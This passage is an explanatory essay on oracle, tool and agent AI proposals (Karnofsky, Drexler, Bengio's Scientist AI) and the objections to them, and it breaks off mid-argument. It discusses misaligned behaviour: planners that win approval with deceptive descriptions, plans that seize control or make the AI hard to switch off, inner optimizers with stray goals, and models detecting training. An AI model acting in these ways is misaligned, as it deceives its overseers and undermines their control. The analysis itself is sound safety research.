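# Are Oracle and Tool AIs Safe and Competitive? The Arguments Against Them and the Replies

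## What oracle AI, tool AI and agents are

Oracle AI and tool AI are two proposals for getting useful work out of very capable AI without letting it act. An oracle AI answers questions, and its designers intend those answers to be its only effect on the world. A tool AI works out options or information, displays them, and leaves every decision and action to people. An agent, by contrast, chooses and carries out actions to achieve a goal. The proposals appeal to people who fear losing control of advanced AI, because the usual account of how that would happen begins with an AI doing something nobody approved. Critics reply that an AI that cannot act is still dangerous, or that hardly anyone will settle for one.

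Driving directions can illustrate all three. A program that answers "How long will it take to get to the airport?" with "42 minutes" is an oracle. A program that shows three routes on a map, with the time and tolls for each, and lets the driver pick one is a tool. A car that takes the destination and drives there is an agent. The three differ in how much they leave to a person, but much of the arithmetic may be the same, because all three must estimate how long each stretch of road will take, and both the tool and the agent must compare routes.

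### How such systems learn

Programmers set up a modern AI model with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, and a training procedure adjusts them, so nobody writes the model's rules by hand. In supervised learning, the procedure matches the model's outputs to recorded correct answers. For the travel-time oracle, engineers would collect past trips, each with its route, time of day and duration. Suppose the model estimates 30 minutes for a trip that took 42. The training loss measures the error. With squared error, a common choice, it is (42 − 30)², or 144. The procedure shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, so the next estimate might be 37 and the loss 25. It repeats this over millions of trips. The result is a predictor, a model trained to give accurate probabilities or estimates for events or text. Most proposed oracles are built around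 one. The trips in the training data ended before the model made its estimates, so the estimates could not have changed how long the trips took.

Reinforcement learning trains a model on the results of its actions. Engineers teaching a model to drive, for example, have no record of the correct steering angle for every moment, so they let it drive, usually in a simulator, and give it a reward of, say, 1 for reaching the airport within the hour and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the sequences of actions that led to reward more likely, and it can find manoeuvres no engineer had thought of. Because this training selects models for the effects of their outputs, safety researchers tend to associate it with agents. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen describes the tool AI proposal largely as a decision to avoid reinforcement learning. For example, a tool AI would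 learn from chemical structures labelled by whether each turned out to be a useful drug, and would then classify new structures, while doctors ran the trials and decided what to give patients.

The loss or the reward determines what training selects for, but not how the finished model works internally. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on some objective represented within it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. A route planner that scores routes and keeps the best one is an optimizer by design, even though it doesn't drive the car. An inner optimizer (a "mesa-optimizer" in the paper) is a goal-seeking process that nobody designed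 but that arises inside a trained model because searching helped with the training task.

An inner optimizer's goal may differ from the one its designers intended. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a model that learns to run mazes for a reward of 1 whenever it reaches a door. Every door in training happens to be red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn exactly the same reward. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects, the model may run skilfully to the red objects, because its abilities have carried over but the intended goal has not. They also cite evolution, though only as an analogy, since it selected organisms for passing on their genes but produced humans who sometimes decide to have no children.

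Hubinger and colleagues also say that whether a model, such as an oracle, contains an optimizer depends on its internal structure and can't be determined from its behaviour alone. Their examples come mostly from reinforcement learning, but they hold that optimization could in principle arise in any sufficiently expressive learned system, which would include a predictor trained only on past trips. In 2019 they thought the conditions that produce inner optimizers were very poorly understood.

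### Where the proposals came from

LessWrong's *Oracle AI*, an entry in the wiki of a forum where much of this debate took place, credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with the name. The tool proposal dates from 10 May 2011, when Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, spoke by phone with the programmer and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn about the Singularity Institute, a research organisation that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) later released an edited transcript along with the emails that followed. Karnofsky thought that a computer able to calculate what the world would look like after each possible action could just as well report the results as act on them. His model was Google Maps, which, he pointed out, "doesn't drive your car". By mid-May he had sketched a program that goes through a list of possible actions, predicts the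 outcome of each from a fixed body of data, scores the outcomes by what the user asked for, and ends by reporting the best action.

A year later, on 11 May 2012, *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) brought the idea to a wider public. A LessWrong reader posted its passage on tools separately as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*. That passage contains the definition that most later writers start from. Both a tool and an agent first calculate which action A would maximize some parameter P, given a data set D. An agent then executes A, while a tool summarizes the calculation for the user, including the likely intermediate outcomes of A and which other actions scored well. Karnofsky expected that replacing execution with a summary would make advanced AI far safer.

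That same spring, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, defined an oracle as an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions" and examined ways of controlling one. They judged that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. The journal *Minds and Machines* published the paper in June, but Karnofsky already knew it and objected to its starting point, an AI that has goals of its own and must be confined. Karnofsky's tool had no goals. The disagreement has continued because "oracle" can mean either a confined agent or a system that only calculates, and arguments against the first do not automatically apply to the second.

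Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) sorted the proposals into four types, which it calls castes. Tallinn had mentioned three of them to Karnofsky in 2011, while the book was still in preparation. According to Katja Grace's reading-group notes, *Superintelligence 15*, an oracle only answers questions, a genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one, and a sovereign acts on its own in the world, possibly pursuing long-range objectives. For example, a driverless taxi that takes one fare at a time is a genie, while a system with a standing mandate to keep a whole city's traffic moving is a sovereign. The fourth type is the tool, which Bostrom defines as a "system not designed to exhibit goal-directed behaviour", as quoted by a participant in the discussion under *Superintelligence 16*.

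### Why the categories blur

The definitions overlap. Bostrom allows that an oracle may be either a tool that is not agent-like or a rational agent that can act only through its answers. Arbital's *Oracle*, an entry in another reference work on AI safety, classifies oracles as a kind of genie. In her notes, Grace tries to clarify the categories by rating how far an AI acts on a set of preferences and how much ongoing control people have over what it does. Tools still fall in two places on these scales, since one can imagine a program that reads scientific papers all day and writes good popular books with no supervision and no particular goal.

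The types also blur in practice because each makes a good component for the others. If someone asks the travel-time oracle about every possible route, the list of answers does a tool's job. If a car then automatically follows the top route on the list, the result is an agent. Tallinn raised this in 2011 with the example of someone connecting a trivial "master" program to a well-behaved oracle. The program repeatedly queries the oracle about which packets of data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. When Tallinn asked whether it would be rather trivial to turn Karnofsky's tool into an acting system with such a loop, Karnofsky answered, "Probably though not definitely."

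Engineers now call such a master program a scaffold. It is ordinary code that calls a model repeatedly, gives it tools such as a web browser or a file system, and acts on its outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an AI agent in this way, as a general-purpose model set up to plan, reason and use tools repeatedly until it completes a task.

Chat models such as those behind ChatGPT cross most of these boundaries during development and use. Training starts with predicting the next word of a huge body of text, a form of supervised learning in which the text itself supplies the correct answers. At this stage the model is a predictor and seems suited to becoming an oracle, although Gwern observes that GPT-3, a text predictor from 2020, could already imitate agents well because agents wrote so much of its training text. Developers then add reinforcement learning, rewarding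 answers that people rate highly and, for mathematics and programming, solutions that pass an automatic check. In a chat window the model still only answers questions, but its training has now selected it for results. Finally, somebody puts it in a scaffold and asks it to buy a train ticket. The model still produces only text, but the scaffold acts on that text. The model writes a search request, the scaffold runs the search and returns the page, and the model writes the next instruction, until the ticket is bought.

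It helps to ask what a system's training rewarded and what the surrounding code does with its outputs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly distinguishes an AI model, the engine that predicts or decides, from an AI system, the whole application around it. The answer to one question doesn't determine the other, because developers can use a model trained heavily on results just to answer questions, or build an agent around a model trained only to predict.

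How today's leading systems are classified depends on how strictly one defines an agent, and Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, call existing definitions "nebulous". To enter their index, a system had to do most of a task without step-by-step input; pursue a high-level goal through at least three tool calls of its own; change its surroundings, which in practice meant being able to write to a computer; and handle vague instructions across different tasks. These criteria require less independence than the Singapore definition, which describes agents as working with little to no human oversight. A product could qualify for the index if the user and the system planned and carried out the work together.

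Thirty widely used products met the conditions at the end of 2025. Thirteen were business platforms for automating office work, five operated a browser or a whole device, and twelve were chat applications with tools, including ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code. Staufer and colleagues separated the web-search functions of ChatGPT and Claude from the browser agents because search functions mostly find and summarize pages, which is close to what Karnofsky meant by a tool. Nearly all thirty agents ran on models from the OpenAI GPT, Anthropic Claude or Google Gemini families, which also answer questions in ordinary chat windows. The leading systems of late 2026 are agents that a user can still run as oracles or tools.

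### Two charges and four objections

Critics make two separate arguments against oracles and tools. One is that they are unsafe, because a powerful enough AI could do great harm through its answers alone. The other is that they are uncompetitive, because even a perfectly safe tool would lose out to agents that do more. A law or an agreement among developers could in principle solve the competitiveness problem, but if tools are unsafe, the danger would remain even if everyone complied.

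Three of the main objections concern safety. The objection from planning is that any system able to find extremely effective plans must contain a powerful search, which can turn up harmful plans or take harmful steps of its own, whoever is supposed to carry them out. The objection from self-fulfilling prediction, which a commenter under Karnofsky's essay had already sketched in 2012, is that people act on forecasts, so a predictor can be accurate by issuing forecasts that make themselves come true, however bad the outcome. The objection from hostile messages is that an oracle asked to predict the future may pass on text that a later, misaligned agent wrote to influence the people reading it now. The objection from competition, which supports the second charge, is that agents will outperform tools, because waiting for people is slow and perhaps also because a system that can choose its own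 actions learns and reasons better, so users and developers will turn to agents.

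## The case for building AI that answers and does not act

Defenders of oracle and tool AIs argue that a very capable AI can give people most of what they want from it, such as forecasts, designs and plans, without having goals of its own or the power to act. Karnofsky based his argument on how a planning program is structured. Later defenders have had to base theirs on how developers train a model, because programmers no longer write the part that makes predictions.

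### Replacing the last step

Karnofsky's tool and an agent share the same calculation, so a programmer can replace the line that executes the best action with one that displays it. In the program Karnofsky sketched in emails that he and Tallinn released, this last line, "report", breaks the action into parts and displays the predicted consequences at different times and under different assumptions. The user can then add a constraint and run the program again, as a driver might request a new route that avoids a certain road.

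Karnofsky asked Tallinn which part of the program worried him. Karnofsky thought that only the prediction function, which estimates the outcome of each action, had to do anything beyond the abilities of existing people and computers. Tallinn replied that this function was what concerned him. Tallinn had also asked what would happen if someone gave an oracle a very hard mathematical problem, and what would guarantee that its efforts to solve it had no harmful side effects. Karnofsky thought this was a reasonable question for anyone who feared that their oracle was unsafe, but he didn't think it applied to a program that only ran existing data through existing hardware and reported the result.

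Karnofsky based his claim that a tool has no motive to deceive on the same design. Google Maps isn't trying to maximize any single parameter, he wrote in 2012, in a passage quoted in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, so "it has no reason to try to 'trick' me". A navigation program rewarded whenever a driver takes a toll road could get more reward by exaggerating the delays on the free road, while a program trained only to reduce the error in its estimates of past trips would gain nothing by exaggerating. In the passage reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, Karnofsky granted that one could describe Google Maps as if it had a utility function (a numerical score for outcomes), but he denied that it sought to maximize one.

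Displaying a plan also gives someone the chance to reject it. The LessWrong post *Tools versus agents* describes an AI that is asked to prevent human suffering and comes up with two plans, killing everyone and curing all diseases. An agent might carry out whichever plan scored higher, whereas a tool would show both, and presumably nobody would choose the first.

Karnofsky still called his imagined tool enormously dangerous, because it would help its users get whatever they wanted. He worried more about a person using it to take over the world than about the program doing so. He thought it would be safe with a well-meaning user who was willing to accept checks and balances from other people. His argument therefore addresses only the risk from the AI's own goals.

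Karnofsky's argument also depended on a guess about how the prediction function would be built. He expected people to understand prediction well enough to program it, as they had with arithmetic, where computers surpassed people almost immediately without rewriting their own code. He doubted that a general intelligence could learn by trial and error, since that seemed to require a perfect simulation of the world. Developers instead built today's systems by training very large models, partly by trial and error, and nobody can tell from the code what such a model is doing. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute objected that a search for high-scoring plans would be dangerous even in the kind of program Karnofsky described. Developers of a trained model must also find a way to show that its prediction function contains no goals.

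### Many services instead of one agent

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, questioned whether advanced AI had to be a single powerful mind. Theorists had usually pictured it as a rational agent maximizing a utility function, an abstraction that began as an idealized model of human decision makers. Drexler, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, looked instead at the task-performing systems that AI developers actually produce. He expected these to multiply and improve until, together, they could do practically anything people wanted, and he called this comprehensive AI services. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* puts his question as "what if future AI looks a lot like current AI, but better?" and uses Google Translate as its example. Even a vastly better version that could handle puns and obscure dialects would only translate.

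A company looking for a new drug might use one service to search the literature, another to propose molecules, a third to predict their toxicity and a fourth to draft a trial. Staff would decide what to pass from one to the next, and no single system would have the job of getting the drug to market. Drexler's collection of services can still be general, because one of its services is to develop new ones. AI could speed up AI research in this way without any system rewriting itself.

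Drexler's proposal is less strict than Karnofsky's because it allows a service to act. A program that drives a delivery van across town is a service, and its safety comes from its narrow task. The proposal also includes a forecast, which has been only partly right. Companies do sell AI as a service, but general chat models now handle translation along with many other tasks, and most of the agents that Staufer and colleagues indexed run on models from three families. The division of labour that Drexler described is still possible with such models, but somebody would have to impose it.

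### Scientist AI

The most developed recent proposal comes from Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who founded the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025. In a post about its research plan, Bengio asked whether it was still wise to model AI on human intelligence, including its biases and capacity for deception. He returned to the subject in September 2026 in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, after agents had escaped containment and launched cyberattacks. He hypothesizes that both main stages of training contribute to such behavior. Models first learn to imitate text by people who were pursuing goals, and they pick up those goals along with the patterns in the text. Reinforcement learning then rewards results, including the approval of human raters, whom a model can flatter or mislead.

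In 2025, Bengio and twelve co-authors proposed an alternative, Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. It would generate theories to explain its observations and use them to answer questions, without acting on the world. In a later overview, LawZero researchers divided agency into affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence, and explained that Scientist AI is meant to be highly intelligent but have few affordances and little goal-directedness. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) then specified the predictor, its central component, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, and tried to prove that training would be unlikely to make it dangerous.

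An ordinary language model trains on raw text, so if the text contains a lie, the model learns to produce the lie in similar contexts. In Scientist AI, a preliminary step called contextualization would turn almost all text into records of who said what, where and when. For example, the Flat Earth Society states in its FAQ that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. Contextualization would turn this into a record that the society said so in 2025. The record is true even though the claim is false. Only direct measurements, proven statements and the outputs of executed code would enter the data as facts.

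The predictor then estimates the probability that a statement is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of entering "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and getting back 0.05. The target is the Bayesian posterior, which is the prior probability updated on all the evidence. Suppose a new compound has a 20% prior probability of lowering blood pressure, and its manufacturer announces that it does. If the probability of that announcement is 0.9 when the claim is true and 0.6 when it is false, the posterior is (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6), or about 27%. If the same claim came from a careful trial, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.05, the posterior would be 80%, so the records have to keep the source of each statement.

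For harder questions, a component called the Explainer proposes sets of intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof sketch. The predictor assigns each statement a probability, and the system averages over several sets. Whenever a record says that someone claimed X, the Explainer must include "X is true" among the possible explanations. Bengio and colleagues expect this to make the predictor less prone to imitation. Their reasoning is that a single fact about the compound can explain what hundreds of papers in several languages say about it, while a model that only imitated the papers would have to account for each one separately.

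That expectation could be wrong. Outside mathematics and the experimental sciences, nearly all the data would be records of what people said, and the predictor might learn to treat "X is true" as meaning "reliable people say X". Both meanings would give the same answer on many questions, so the mistake would be hard to notice. Bengio and colleagues treat the expectation as an assumption to test, for instance by checking whether the predictor answers consistently when a statement is paraphrased, translated or contradicted.

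### Training without regard to consequences

Bengio and colleagues call the predictor disinterested because they want it to have no stake in what its answers bring about. They try to secure this with consequence-invariant training, which never rewards, penalizes or ranks a predictor for the actual or predicted effects of its deployed answers on the world. This excludes reinforcement learning on real-world outcomes and training on user approval. It also restricts how developers choose between the versions of a model they routinely save during training. They may not try two versions for a month and keep the one whose forecasts proved more accurate, because the forecasts could have influenced events during that month, and the comparison might favour a version that had made its own forecasts come true. Under the 2026 design, developers must choose between versions using only the fixed data.

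The predictor can still answer questions about consequences, including the consequences of its own answers. It should be able to give a probability for what would happen if a certain forecast were published, as it would for any other question. If several forecasts would each come true once published, ordinary code outside the predictor selects one using explicit rules that people can audit.

There is also a formal definition, which uses symmetry. For example, a counter might start at 0 and move one step left or right at a time, with the published forecast slightly shifting the odds of each step. Apart from the forecast, nothing distinguishes left from right. The definition rules out a predictor whose answers steer the counter towards +5, because it would be treating +5 differently from −5. It doesn't rule out steering the counter towards 0, since 0 is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues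 point out this gap. They also say that the formal condition is hard to test from a model's behaviour and that its exact relation to the informal rule has not yet been worked out.

The informal rule may be harder to follow than it looks, because it restricts developers as well as code. Developers can add observations made after deployment to the data for the next predictor, as ordinary records, but they must not let deployment outcomes influence which predictor they select. A company would break the rule if it dropped a training method because customers disliked the resulting model.

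### The guardrail

The predictor's answers go to a scaffold, which decides whether to release them. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold uses the predictor to estimate the probability of a harm that the designers specified in advance, both if the answer is released and if it isn't. LawZero's example is a user who asks whether a certain procedure would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would, but also a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to a harm on the designers' list, so the scaffold returns "noprediction".

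The rule compares log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of harm. If releasing the answer raised that probability from 1% to 30%, the odds would rise from 1:99 to 30:70, a factor of about 42, and the log-odds would rise by about 3.7. The scaffold withholds any answer that raises the log-odds by a chosen threshold or more. This makes sense only where withholding an answer is the cautious choice. A system that warns hospitals about failing equipment would need a different rule, since withholding a warning could kill someone.

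The guardrail depends on the honesty of the same predictor whose answers it checks. If the predictor systematically underestimated harm, the guardrail would let dangerous answers through. The safety theorem is about how likely training is to produce such a predictor.

### The safety bound

Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it, with the guardrail in place, would raise the log-odds of the specified harm by more than an allowed amount, compared with never answering at all. The comparison uses the probabilities of the ideal Bayesian posterior. Their theorem says that at every step of training

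probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

To define R_shell, they sort all possible predictors into bands by training loss, so that each band contains predictors about equally far from the ideal one. For each band, they ask what fraction of the predictors produced by random initialization, the starting point of training, is dangerous. R_shell is the largest of these fractions. C_bad is an upper limit on how many times training can multiply the dangerous fraction within a band. If at most one in a billion predictors in any band were dangerous at initialization, and training could multiply that fraction by at most a thousand, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

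In the proof, the original dangerous fraction within each band is at most R_shell, and training multiplies it by at most C_bad. The average over the bands is therefore at most C_bad times R_shell. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem is simple algebra once the limit on training is accepted. Whether the bound is reassuring depends on the sizes of C_bad and R_shell, and neither can be calculated directly in practice.

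They expect R_shell to be small because serious harm usually takes many coordinated errors. They imagine the predictor as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms a hundred initially healthy users. To let this happen, the predictor might have to misjudge a hundred crucial messages to each user, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, the fraction making all of them would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

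The estimated fraction is so small almost entirely because it treats the errors as independent. Errors in a trained model tend to have common causes, and a predictor that underestimated the harm of flattery in general might misjudge all 10,000 messages for that one reason. If 1% of predictors had this flaw, the dangerous fraction would be 1%. Bengio and colleagues offer the number only as an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. They also concede that their more detailed estimate of rarity can fail if harmful errors lie along directions in which a model can vary without much effect on its loss. The claim that R_shell is small is therefore a conjecture about which errors occur together, and it seems doubtful for a general flaw like this one.

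R_shell is also hard to measure. Randomly initialized networks are almost never accurate, so sampling them provides very little information about the low-loss bands where a useful predictor would be. Bengio and colleagues suggest searching narrow bands for dangerous predictors. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not prove it.

The case for a small C_bad rests on consequence-invariant training. This training does not reward a predictor for the effects of its predictions, harmful or otherwise, so it does not directly favour dangerous predictors. It might still favour them by accident. An inner optimizer could arise because internal search improves predictions, and its goal might then extend to influencing the world. The 2026 paper replies that such a predictor would have to give coordinated wrong answers to questions about harm, and that training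 includes these questions and penalizes wrong answers.

How much protection this gives depends on how often the errors occur. If questions about harm made up 1% of training and a predictor got one in a thousand of them badly wrong, only one training question in 100,000 would be affected, and its average loss would hardly change. A predictor that could recognize training might avoid even those errors until deployment. An experiment by LawZero researchers makes this slightly more plausible. When they masked or added noise to the internal activity of language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, the models could detect and locate the disturbance, often with perfect accuracy. Some training methods use this kind of masking, so the researchers discuss whether models might be able to tell from their internal activity that they are being trained. Scientist AI's predictor would not start from an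 ordinary language model like these, but nothing in its design obviously prevents it from having the same ability.

Readers who doubt the limit on C_bad can rely on a simpler result in the paper. With enough computing power, the predictor should approach the ideal posterior, and if the ideal posterior is safe behind the guardrail, the trained predictor will be too. The result doesn't specify how much computing power is enough. It also assumes that answers that are acceptable individually are acceptable together. If each of a thousand answers added 0.01 to the log-odds of harm, and the effects were additive, the total would be 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000. A real deployment would need a limit on the total risk, and the paper leaves the details to future work.

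### What the proof leaves out, and what exists so far

LawZero's announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), says that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety, but this claim covers only the danger of hidden goals in the predictor itself. Bengio and colleagues exclude deliberate misuse, so a malicious owner remains as much of a problem as in Karnofsky's emails. They exclude honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, which could also be disastrous if people relied on the answer. They leave open whether the guarantee holds when several predictors interact, and they do not cover the safety of agents built on top of the predictor. The theorem takes the designers' definition of harm as given and assumes that nobody has chosen the data or the prior to steer the results.

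Proponents do not claim that the proposal removes agency from every system that uses it. If a task requires searching the web or running experiments, the scaffold around the predictor can do this under explicit rules. It can also call on an untrusted agent and use the predictor to check the agent's proposed actions. This is part of their answer to the worry that agents will outcompete oracles in the market, but it means the finished product may be an agent that contains an oracle.

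Much of the design exists only as a specification. The 2026 paper lists what contextualization must achieve but gives no complete algorithm, and it reports no experiments with a trained Scientist AI predictor. The full design calls for training a predictor from scratch, but the paper suggests that fine-tuning an existing language model on contextualized data could provide early evidence about safety and accuracy. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chip maker NVIDIA for training and evaluating the core components at scale.

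Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026, says that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. They will first be used as guardrails for systems such as Claude and Gemini, blocking actions that seem too likely to cause harm. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* also says that the immediate goal is a tool that attaches to existing models, and that a possible alternative to ChatGPT or Claude would come only later. The leading project to build a non-agentic AI is therefore, for now, preparing it to work alongside agents, and the 2026 bound does not establish that the combination is safe.

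## The objection that finding good plans is already dangerous

Yudkowsky, Stuart Armstrong and Nate Soares all hold that most of the danger comes from a machine's ability to find plans that work, and that who carries the plans out matters much less. Yudkowsky answered Karnofsky in 2012, and Armstrong and Soares later added their own arguments. Karnofsky's tool would have to find the best action before it could report anything, which is harder than the Scientist AI predictor's task of giving probabilities for statements that somebody else has written.

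### Yudkowsky's reply to Karnofsky

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky pointed out that, unlike the planner in Karnofsky's sketch, no real planner tries every possible action. Even Google Maps doesn't check every route. Route-finding programs use rough estimates of the remaining distance to choose which roads to examine, and some of the faster ones return a route that is only close to the best. For a problem like curing a disease, a planner could examine only a tiny part of the possibilities. Its answer would therefore depend partly on the user's goal and partly on which plans its search happened to generate most easily, which nobody chose.

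Yudkowsky used the Rubik's Cube to show how hard it can be to search for a plan even when prediction is perfect. A computer can calculate exactly where any sequence of turns will leave the cube. Yet by his account, researchers took about 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. To do this, they studied the puzzle's structure and invented new algorithms. He concluded that a planner able to beat humanity at such problems would have to do original research and write its own code, whereas Karnofsky had expected only the prediction function to need new abilities.

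Reporting a plan to users is difficult too. If Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, recommends a pawn move and the player asks why, the full answer is a tree of billions of positions. If a planner recommends a DNA sequence for a cancer-curing protein, its users may be unable to check that the protein folds as predicted. After taking a dozen such answers on trust, they will probably ask for plans they can understand. To satisfy them, the program must predict what they will believe after reading each possible explanation and choose its words for that effect. If its score depends on the outcome, a false explanation that leads users to do the right thing will score higher than a true one that doesn't.

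A short summary can't list every consequence of a plan, either. In a later exchange with Karnofsky, Yudkowsky imagined a plan that frees a large amount of computer storage by overwriting everyone's music collections. A summary could describe the extra storage accurately and leave out the music, while one that listed every changed file would be too long to read. Choosing what to mention requires knowledge of what people care about, which an agent would also need to act safely. Yudkowsky therefore thought that building a safe planner would take almost the same expertise as building a safe agent. He allowed that a planner might be the better choice, but objected that an instruction to only make suggestions was "just more English" until somebody turned it into mathematics.

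In *Tools versus agents*, also from 2012, Armstrong agreed that nearly all of the problem lay in the summary, and added that people can't easily train a program to write good summaries. They could compare two summaries and pick the better one only if they already knew what the plan would do. Training on toy problems and spot checks would help, but wouldn't guarantee accurate summaries of plans that affect the whole future.

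Armstrong also considered what happens when people carry out the plan. An agent could follow a plan to kill named people one after another. Human staff would stop after the first death or two, so the plan would fail, and a tool that rates plans by their chance of success would not propose it. This filters out crude plans, which is an advantage over an agent. But it also favours plans that people cannot stop once they have begun, or never want to stop, so the filter is weakest against plans whose harm stays hidden until late.

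### Why tools might "want" to become agents

In 2014 Armstrong put the idea more simply in *Tools want to become agents*, which has a similar title to Gwern's essay on competition but makes a different argument. It has four steps:

1. Someone asks a tool for the best realistic plan to reach a goal, using only the resources its controller has, such as money, energy and influence.
2. The best plan uses those resources as effectively and economically as possible.
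3. The controller's resources include the tool itself, and if the tool is very intelligent, it is the most effective of them.
4. For almost any goal, therefore, the best plan is to turn the tool into an agent with that goal.

In this argument, the tool ranks "Make me an agent" highest because that plan best achieves the user's goal, not because the tool desires freedom. A route search ranks a motorway highest for the same kind of reason. The more capable the tool is, the better this plan becomes.

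The fourth step also depends on the assumption that the tool achieves more by acting than by giving advice. This is probably false for a question such as how thick a bridge cable should be. When commenters pressed him, Armstrong said that he could certainly construct a toy case in which the tool's top plan was to become an agent, but that working out how far this generalized to real systems was a much longer project.

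He also described indirect versions. A complicated plan might turn the tool into an agent as a side effect, or a plan might lead someone to copy the software into an agent's design. A plan might also get people to consult the tool often and always follow its advice. The tool would then direct the project much as an agent would, without any change to its code. Armstrong had made a similar point in 2012, when he wrote that plans work better with the AI overseeing them, so a search for effective plans will favour those that keep bringing people back for more advice.

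### Three plans for safer roads

Suppose a city wants to halve its road deaths within five years and asks a planner how to do it. The planner estimates that speed cameras have a 40% chance of success and that rebuilding the worst junctions has a 60% chance. Its third plan is to rebuild the junctions and also put the planner in charge of the project, with control of the traffic lights and the budget. Rebuilding alone fails 40% of the time, usually because something unexpected happens. If the planner could respond to these surprises and fix three-quarters of the failures, the third plan would have a 90% chance of success, the highest of the three.

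An honest tool would display this plan, and the council could refuse it or tell the planner to exclude any plan that gives an AI control. The next-best plan might then be for engineers to ask the planner for new settings every morning and enter them by hand. If this had an 85% chance of success, it would still beat the other two, and it would obey the new rule as written. To exclude it as well, the council would have to say how much reliance on the planner's advice is too much.

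One commenter under *Tools want to become agents* thought it would help to make the planner stop after answering, because a tool told to do a finite task and stop would disobey if it created an agent to pursue the task. By the same reasoning, a tool told to make a million paperclips and stop would not turn into an agent that wants paperclips forever. Armstrong replied that a tool told to suggest a plan and stop can still suggest a plan that makes it an agent. In the city's case, the council would still have the handover plan after the program ended.

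The commenter was right that a bounded task gives a planner no reason to persist once the task is finished. If the city's goal ends after five years, the planner gains nothing from staying in charge for a sixth. But switching it off during those five years would cut the chance of success from 90% to 60%, so a search for the plan most likely to succeed would tend to favour plans that make the planner hard to switch off. The reply is more convincing when the task is small. If the city asks only for tonight's traffic-light timings and scores the planner only on tonight's traffic, control of next year's budget adds nothing to the score. Designers can go further and fix the score before anyone acts on the answer, so that no later event can affect it, but the score then has to depend on how good the answer looks at the time.

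Scoring by human approval has the opposite problem. It makes an openly alarming plan unattractive, but it rewards good presentation. Suppose the planner can predict how likely the council is to adopt each plan, and can choose how to describe it:

| Plan, as described to the council | Success if carried out | Chance of adoption | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed cameras | 40% | 50% | 20% |
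| Rebuilt junctions | 60% | 70% | 42% |
| Handover, described plainly | 90% | 20% | 18% |
| Handover, described as "adaptive traffic management" | 90% | 80% | 72% |

When plans are described plainly, scoring them by approval leads the planner to recommend rebuilding the junctions. If the planner can also search over descriptions, the vague version of the handover plan scores highest, both on approval alone and on the chance that the council adopts the plan and it succeeds. Human review still helps if the planner produces its plans without regard to what reviewers will like. The problem starts when predicted approval becomes part of what the planner searches for, because the protection from review then depends on how well people can check advice.

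Asking for a forecast makes a larger difference. City engineers write the junction plan themselves and ask what would happen if the city carried it out, and the system gives a 60% chance that road deaths would halve. It hasn't compared the plan with any others, and it never mentions the handover plan unless somebody writes that plan and asks about it. Its training rewards it for the accuracy of the 60% estimate and gives it no reward for the engineers going ahead.

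This protection weakens if people rebuild the search outside the predictor. An engineer could write a script that generates 1,000 plans, gets a forecast for each and shows the council only the one with the best forecast. The script then does the planner's job, and it also tends to select plans that the predictor overrates. Suppose all 1,000 plans have a 50% chance of success and the predictor's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. The best-looking plan will typically have a forecast above 80%. If the predictor underestimates the harm that some plans would do to people, a search this wide will tend to find those plans too. The danger grows with the number and variety of plans compared, so comparing three plans that engineers wrote and understand is much less dangerous than comparing a million that nobody has read.

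### Choosing an answer and choosing how to present it

Karnofsky answered the problem in the last row of the table. He had argued in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* that a tool has no reason to deceive, and he made that argument more precise in a comment under Yudkowsky's reply. The program would compute the best policy and then "print" it with a fixed algorithm not driven by a utility function. Another fixed algorithm would answer questions about the policy's effects. If the policy looked destructive, the programmers would adjust the goal and run the program again. People would carry out a policy only once it looked safe.

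The difference between this tool and the one Yudkowsky feared can be written in two lines:

report of the best plan = description of the plan *a* that maximizes P(success | people carry out *a*)

most effective report = the message *m* that maximizes P(success | people read *m*)

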